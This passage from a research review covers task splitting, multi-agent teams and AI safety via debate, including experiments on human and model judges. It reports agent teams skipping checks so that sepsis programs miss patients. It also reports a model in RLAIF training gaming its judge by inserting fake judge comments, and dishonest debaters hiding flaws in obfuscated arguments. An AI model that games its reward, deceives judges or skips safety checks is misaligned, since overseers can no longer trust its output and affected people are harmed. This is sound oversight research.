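| Classify nearly every entry in a text and combine the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Compare nearly all pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The documents for the research questions did not fit into GPT-5's context, and most of the gain came from storing them outside it. Calling other models added only a few points there, but it helped much more when the model had to interpret nearly every entry, because code alone could only look for keywords. Reppert and colleagues found something similar with placebos.

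The extra cost was often small. Comparing pairs cost $0.33 per question with one level of calls, compared with $0.16 for GPT-5 alone. Answering a research question cost $0.99, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 that Zhang and colleagues estimated for having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once. But costs varied widely because some runs kept making calls without finding an answer.

More levels of calls did not always help. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, scored 66 on the questions about code when it could not call other models, but only 44 with three levels. It often made mistakes in the code it wrote, and calling more copies of itself spread those mistakes.

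Another test used long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with one level of calls, but its score fell from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to split the problems, it solved 65.6% overall and beat its unaided score in every subject. The model could carry out a good split much more reliably than it could find one. Stuhlmüller had hoped that splits could be worked out within the tree itself, but on this evidence the models tested were still weak at this.

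### When splitting is a waste

*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of splitting a task, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The baseline was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning in a single reply. On school arithmetic, chain of thought was right 93.2% of the time and used about 400 tokens per problem. Methods that made separate calls for separate steps were right 90.7% to 92.3% of the time and used 1,900 to 2,700 tokens. On harder competition problems, the best of these methods was about one percentage point more accurate than chain of thought but used nearly twelve times as many tokens.

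Splitting helped when the model had to write a story that included the answers to five trivia questions. A method that planned the subtasks and tracked which ones depended on others scored 64.6%, compared with 49.8% for chain of thought, but used almost six times as many tokens. The score measured only how many correct answers appeared in the story, not how good the story was. The trivia questions were also unusually easy to separate, because none of them depended on the answer to another.

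Liu and colleagues then had a model choose a method for each problem and try another if the answer looked doubtful. About 85% of the time, the model chose to answer in a single call. On a test that required reading several documents, this approach did about as well as the best splitting method while using a quarter of the tokens.

They also varied the sizes of the model that planned the split and the model that carried it out. On competition mathematics, using a larger model to carry out the steps helped more than using a larger one to plan them. This seems to conflict with the gains Zhang and colleagues got from their hints, but the tasks were different. Competition problems are short, so a rough plan may be enough, while a bad split can ruin a long problem with many connected parts.

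### Teams that check less

Developers increasingly divide large jobs among teams of agents, each with its own role and context. Such teams can be more capable than one agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. In their own study, they found that agents in teams also checked their work less.

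In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so a program that met the budget could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them had sepsis, the agents had to choose between the two goals. Either a single agent did the whole job or a team did, with a manager dividing it among eight programmers who could not message one another.

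The programs that teams wrote usually missed more sepsis patients than those a single agent wrote. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, while two less capable models showed gaps of only 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, did not reliably predict how its team would behave.

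Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it missed patients. Even when they discovered this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. A model identified the behaviours from the agents' records, and its labels could have been influenced by knowing how each run had turned out. The explanation worked less well for news recommendations, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

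Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document saying what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it. With both changes, the teams' sepsis programs caught about as many cases as the single agents' programs, or more. On the news task, they closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams still scored 8 points lower.

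The study treats the single agent's choice between the two goals as the right one, but a team that missed more patients generally also saved more money. All the models came from Anthropic. Despite these limits, the remedy is awkward for factored cognition, because it works by letting one agent look at the whole, which isolated workspaces are meant to make unnecessary.

### Which kinds of question benefit

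Splitting has been most useful for long texts in which many small readings add up to an answer. A model can check whether each paragraph mentions a placebo, or classify each entry in a list, without knowing much about the rest. Splitting has worked less well when a passage depends on a distant part of the text, or when the problem is that something is missing. For the surgery question, it looks well suited to collecting complication rates from fifty trials, but not to noticing that the trials contain too little information about people who drive at night.

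Very few of these tests were open-ended. The film claims, the questions about papers and the long-text tasks all had right answers. Readers had to judge the quality of the book summaries, but could check them against the books.

Liu and colleagues included some open-ended questions and had another model grade the answers out of 10. On writing tasks, the method that tracked how subtasks depended on one another scored 8.53, compared with 8.28 for answering directly, but it used more than seven times as many tokens. On role-playing, it scored 8.29 against 7.62. A plainer method that worked through its subtasks in order did slightly worse than answering directly on both. These are small differences on a few dozen questions, and a model may grade answers higher for being longer or more thorough.

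Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ordinary clients and others for clients who wanted help with things like evading sanctions. Another model graded the proposals and rated those from teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents as less ethical than those from a single Opus 4.1 agent. The gap was smaller for most other models. Opus 4.1 teams scored higher than the single agent once they had an independent ethics lead with authority over the team. Of these experiments, this one came closest to dividing up a question about what someone ought to do, but it compared teams with a single agent rather than with a person trying to decide.

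## How could a debate help someone judge an answer they cannot check?

In Ought's film-review experiment, the second expert could answer a misleading argument only with quotes, so some misleading arguments went unanswered. A debate removes that limit by letting two opponents argue before a judge and say whatever might expose a weakness in each other's case. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI models this way so that people could supervise models far more knowledgeable than themselves.

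### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, and five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner, who might be whichever debater said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so the two rewards always add up to the same total.

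Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate. The fixed total stops the debaters from cooperating. If the judge could reward both of them for seeming honest, they might agree on a false answer that sounded consistent.

The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy way to win, so the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether it holds for a given kind of question and judge.

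The main example is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after the second or third statement and been wrong to stop there. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

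### One path through the tree

The full case for a holiday destination would cover beaches, weather, prices and much else, but a debate covers only the point in dispute. This makes debate a shortcut through the kind of tree of subquestions that factored cognition uses. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification.

In the earlier tree of 364 questions, which has five levels below the root, Alice answers the main question and three subquestions that she says support her answer. Bob picks the answer he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to support it by answering three more subquestions. After Bob has made five choices, the judge has followed a path of six questions and needs to decide only the last. If Alice's first answer was wrong, there must be a mistake somewhere below it, and Bob will lead the judge there if he can always find it. A judge who chose branches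 at random would have a 1 in 243 chance of reaching a single false claim among the 243 at the bottom.

Alice could also give three true answers that do not support her conclusion, as happened with one of the film reviews. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every round about which main answer is better, given the subanswers. Bob can dispute the answer to that question instead of a subanswer.

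People have less to do in debate than in amplification because they don't have to think of the subquestions. A debate can also be much shorter. Suppose the question is which of a thousand destinations is best. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. An amplification tree that compared destinations in pairs would need about ten levels.

### What an ideal debate could decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, to show how far a debate could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single expert gives this judge a proof to check, the judge can settle any question in the class NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs. With two debaters, Alice can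 defend a "yes" to question q if

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. If longer questions can have longer debates, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomical number of steps. Researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

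For example, suppose Alice counts the primes below a million and her total is one too high. Bob asks for the count in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points out which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

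The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that the judge applies a precise rule without mistakes. It also assumes that the evidence in the debate is genuine, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. Two debaters that both became honest might forget how to expose lies, and one could then start winning by lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the field's theory.

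### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The assumption of perfect play turned out to be the most troublesome. In trials with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

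They illustrated it with RSA-2048, an enormous number made by multiplying two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but working out which one would be a step towards finding the factors, which is far too hard. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent splits that range in two and makes the same claim about each half, so the honest debater has to guess again.

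Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about ordinary arguments, and built obfuscated ones for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater starts with an answer, true or false, and picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the answer follows from the subclaim, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a false answer will probably have assumed several false claims without knowing which ones.

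The judge cannot distrust an argument just for being long, because honest arguments can be long too. If one of the 243 claims at the bottom of the tree is false, checking one claim at random would miss it more than 99% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 219 claims, so the debate would save hardly any work. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can support an argument only if the debaters could find its flaws with the computing power they have, or if the argument would still hold with a few flaws.

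This also affects honest experts. A pattern in hundreds of earlier cases may make a surgeon 90% sure that a patient should avoid an operation. To persuade a judge without medical training, the surgeon would have to rebuild that judgment from simpler claims, and might not be able to spot an error in the resulting argument. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are justified in being confident far more often than they can write out an argument a layperson could check.

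### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make Alice write out every step of her argument before Bob says anything. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw in parts she has yet to write, and Bob can find a flaw by reading through the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) analysed debates of this kind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

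They proved that if an argument has T steps, an honest debater needs slightly more than T units of work to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T. People would read the same small number of sentences from a legal contract, however long it was.

This simple version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version allows their answers to vary, but requires that if the chance of a "yes" to each small question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" to the main question shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgments then grows with K², but still doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the published procedure requires millions of judgments of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind usually use generous constants, so a practical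 version might need far fewer.

One example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice lists every study and explains why she includes or excludes it. For one excluded study, she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods, and Bob disputes her estimate. Human raters then look at only that study. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

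The method works only for arguments that people could check in full if they had the time, and it assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's reasoning may be short while the version people can follow is far too long to write out. The debaters would then have to split the argument as they went, and the old problem would return.

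### Putting odds on each claim

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, has a different job. He says how likely each subclaim is to be true and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate as the standard.

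Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore admit that he doesn't know which subclaim is false without giving Alice an advantage, because she doesn't know either.

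Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can keep this up using only moderately more computing than Alice. If the tree has d levels, then whatever strategy she uses, he can ensure that

$$\text{Alice's expected reward} \le \frac{P(\text{her answer is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. An honest Alice can secure a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, provided that she knows the answer to every subclaim and that her argument is stable.

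The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, overturning that majority would mean discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 30 steps is wrong has a ρ of 30. Barnes and Christiano had suggested trusting arguments that survive a few flaws, and this condition makes that idea precise. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

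An unstable argument loses even if it is true and both debaters know it, so the method errs on the side of rejecting good answers. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, the difference in expected reward between always being right and always being wrong is only about 1/4,096, which is a weak training signal. Adding subclaims can make an argument more stable, but each one multiplies the bound on Bob's computing by about eight. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be misled on a particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and keeping this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

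### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge could read and still decide correctly. They measured reading in bits, or single yes-or-no symbols. Suppose Alice writes out a computation of s simple steps, each combining two earlier results, and Bob writes down the position of a step he says is wrong. The judge reads that position, then Alice's result for that step and the two results it depends on. The total is at most

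$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Most of those bits only tell the judge where to look. They also proved that reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The judge can't do much better, because an answer that depends on every part of a million-bit question requires about 20 bits of reading.

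The result does not help with obfuscated arguments, because it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with realistic debaters and with questions about human values.

### When judges make the same mistakes

A majority vote among several judges can reduce random errors. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Adding judges doesn't correct systematic errors, because many people make the same mistake on the same question. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the related point that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

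Training debaters to win can make rare, systematic errors in human judgement matter much more. Suppose people misjudge one in a hundred of the questions they normally meet. Debaters have a reason to steer every argument towards those questions, so nearly every debate could end on one. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) therefore distinguishes the questions people ordinarily face from those that trained debaters put to them.

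He proposed letting Bob overwrite a small share of the human answers, say 1%, however he likes. Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up despite any errors on that scale. But someone has to decide what the 1% is a share of. Questions about eye surgery make up far less than 1% of everything people ask, so Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them and defeat any argument for or against the operation. A reader of the post made a similar objection using a problem from computer science. Another asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams, which would help only if the teams did not make the same errors.

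Another proposal is to use a diverse jury. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that diverse juries could reduce "judge hacking", their term for the exploitation of judges' systematic errors. If three jurors each have a different blind spot, two will outvote the third on every question, so debaters can't win by exploiting one juror's errors. The vote doesn't help if all three share a blind spot, as copies of one language model might.

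### When the person does the checking

In most of this theory, an idealised judge follows the procedure perfectly and asks people only for occasional judgments, which count as correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a person does the checking and can make mistakes, and a single model defends a claim without an opponent. The person picks something to check, the model supplies the details, and each passed check adds evidence for the claim. The person accepts the claim once there is enough evidence, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out.

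Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. Suppose a check would miss a false claim half the time if done perfectly, and the person makes a mistake on 2% of checks. Eight checks bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, but the person will then reject about 15% of true claims. If they make a mistake on 10% of checks, they need ten checks and will reject about 65% of true claims. No number of checks would give that person low rates of both kinds of error.

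Splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check is easy enough to offset the extra chances for error. The model takes the person's error rate as given, and its accompanying simulations used language models in place of people.

The guarantee also requires a known minimum chance that each check will expose a false claim. In one example, an organiser looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by testing its requirements at random. If there are 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check misses the conflict 99% of the time. The organiser would need about 460 random checks to be 99% sure of finding it, so it would be better to check all 100 requirements once. A single flaw is as hard to find here as in an obfuscated argument, and there is no opponent who might know where to look.

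### Questions that no fact settles

Zhang and colleagues exclude statements that are neither definitely true nor definitely false. Barnes and Christiano had already found that debaters could argue endlessly over what counts as "true", so they asked judges which of two answers was better. Comparing answers avoids some disputes about wording, but the judge still needs a standard for "better".

The surgery debate might narrow to whether this person should accept some chance of halos in order to stop wearing glasses. At that point there is no step to check, and the theory treats the person's response as the right answer, even if they would have responded differently had the debaters phrased the question another way. With a group of raters, the method used for the caffeine review would reward Alice for predicting that half of them would accept the halos, but that would not establish whether this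 person should.

Experts may also disagree about the smaller questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about another. Splitting a question can still help if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but it is not known whether they do so on hard research questions.

Another difficulty is that a debate follows only one consideration to the end, even when the answer depends on weighing many. Irving and colleagues suggested that Alice could summarise all the evidence and Bob could challenge any part of her summary. This works if the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, as costs do. They were not sure it would work when considerations combine in more complicated ways. For example, how much the risk of halos matters depends on how often the person drives at night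 and how much they dislike glasses.

They also wanted judges to reward a debater who argues successfully that a question has no clear answer. Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The judge then has to decide how much doubt is reasonable. Debaters will learn to say that nothing can be known if judges accept this argument too easily, or to sound certain if judges never accept it.

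## Does debate lead judges to the right answer?

Most experiments on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count how often judges get them right. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer. In the standard version, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, as would a judge who picked one of two debaters at random.

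The first experiments, between 2022 and 2024, mostly used reading questions. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not, and could show the judge verified quotes from it. Carro and colleagues summarise the results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Michael's team found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the judge could not see the story. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker models judge, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training models to debate raised judges' accuracy, which an earlier attempt had failed to do. But when Zachary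 Kenton's team let judges see everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably beat a judge answering alone. Debate may therefore have helped in the earlier studies mainly by giving judges evidence they lacked.

### People judging unfamiliar topics

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published a test in which the debaters had no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false but equally detailed. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it paid for research into such flights and concluded they were not viable.

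Each participant chose the statement they believed and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater defended its assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Among the 92 people in this experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so this comparison includes about a third of them.

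With two options, guessing gives 50%. The debate group happened to start well below that, so about half of its gain only brought it up to the level of guessing. The other four groups all started between 50% and 52%. The debate group's final figure also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is not enough on its own to show that these judges did better than guessing.

The judges' changes of mind are more convincing. After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only four switched the other way. With a consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three experiments, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% among about 320 people. This gain is smaller than the main result's but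 more reliable, and the judges ended up clearly more accurate than guessing.

Carro and colleagues had also asked each participant about the topic in general, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% after the debate among people who got this right, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who got it wrong. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. The second group seems to have learned more, but still chose the false statement more often than the true one.

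Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Someone who has to act on an answer could therefore be worse off after a consultancy than before it. Debate raised average confidence less, from 58 to 68, and people's confidence after a debate was a better guide to whether they were right. Carro and colleagues found that 74% of the judgments people made with a confidence of at least 75 were correct.

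The study also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiments, people who had read the same debate were sorted into 72 groups of three, and each group's votes were counted. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighted voting, which gives more weight to more confident voters, raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in the study. The two final figures differ by only two groups out of 72. Voting helped about as much as arithmetic predicts, since three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will produce a right majority 63% of the time.

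Talking in small groups after reading a debate did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and they again became more confident.

### Topics on which people have already made up their minds

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* because many people have strong feelings about it, unlike mirror life. They recruited 34 people who shared the mainstream scientific view and 34 who were sceptical of it. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask them questions. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for a position the researchers had assigned.

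The table shows judges' accuracy before and after hearing the arguments in both studies.

| Study and group | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, main comparison | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

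Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points. Consultancy hurt people with mainstream views and slightly helped the sceptics. For the sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The figures cover 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, but only 68 people judged them, so the figures are less precise than they would be if each session had a different judge.

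In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser could easily mislead people. When participants had started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% still gave the right answer at the end. True arguments were more persuasive. When participants had started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% ended up right. People with mainstream views were less likely to give up a right answer when the adviser had an opponent. They did so in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

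Debate's protection against a wrong adviser matters less when the adviser is usually right. In these studies, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time. A surgeon advising on laser eye surgery is presumably more reliable, so a patient who heard a second surgeon argue the other side would probably gain less than the comparison with consultancy suggests. A fairer test would let the adviser choose which answer to defend.

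### Models as judges

Training requires more debates than people can read, so developers want models to judge them. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments of the same debates from eight models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models barely changed or improved too little to rule out chance.

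These models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be misled by it. To create judges with something to learn, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers but made Claude Sonnet 4's worse. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

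Seven model judges were no more accurate than three, whether they voted or discussed the debate first. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, outnumbered judges gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. With a mixture of models, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This gives some support to the proposal to use diverse juries, but the researchers also told the judges in the mixed panels to adopt different personal backgrounds, which could have caused the improvement instead.

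### When a critic is useful

Debate helps some model judges and not others, perhaps because their ability relative to the debaters differs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposes a solution, and a critic, which is the same model in a different role, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. All three can see the whole problem. The paper compares debate with a version of consultancy in which the proposer argues for its own solution and there is no critic. This is a stronger baseline than consultancy in which the researchers assign the answer to be defended.

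Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For any one kind of solution, F1 combines precision, P, and recall, R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, which penalises a judge that accepts everything. If 70% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table shows how much debate added to macro-F1 and how often, among correct verdicts, the judge worked through the solution itself.

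| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
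| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to summarise. The two conditions always held or failed together, so we can't tell from these five pairings whether one would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update that adds mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues say that the judge needs a minimum level of ability for debate to help.

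The size of the gain depended partly on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

Critics helped mainly by leading judges to reject more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, critics lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. If the verdicts served as rewards, the proposer would be rewarded less often for wrong solutions. On programming problems, adding a second proposer did not help judges as much as adding a critic, so the gain did not come only from giving the judge more answers to read.

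A single critique gave almost all of this benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A developer could therefore ask for one critique instead of running a full debate. But in theory, debate is powerful because it follows a disagreement down through many levels, and an experiment in which later rounds rarely change the verdict does not test that idea. The solutions were also fully visible and fairly short, so a critic could usually point to the mistake at once.

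### Training with an opponent

Debate that helps a judge may stop helping once training rewards the debaters for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems and used the known answers only to measure progress. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

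One copy of the trained model, called Alice, writes a solution, and another copy, called Bob, criticises it. The judge then decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The comparison setup has no Bob, so Alice only has to convince the judge.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. She began adding fake comments from the judge or a critic to her solutions. These appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. This correlation fell steadily. Alice's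 rewards kept rising, but her accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined.

With Bob, the judge's reliability held up for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice with verifiable rewards, which a program computed by comparing her final answers with the known ones, and she reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answers:

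$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Two percentage points is a small gain, and the stability probably matters more. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but one without it would see only Alice's rising rewards and might continue long after her solutions had started to get worse.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. One critique was then no longer enough to keep the judge reliable, but letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy almost back to what it had been with the normal judge and one critique. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that capable judges gain little from further rounds. The results suggest that longer debates may help judges who cannot solve the problem themselves.

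#### How the critic won

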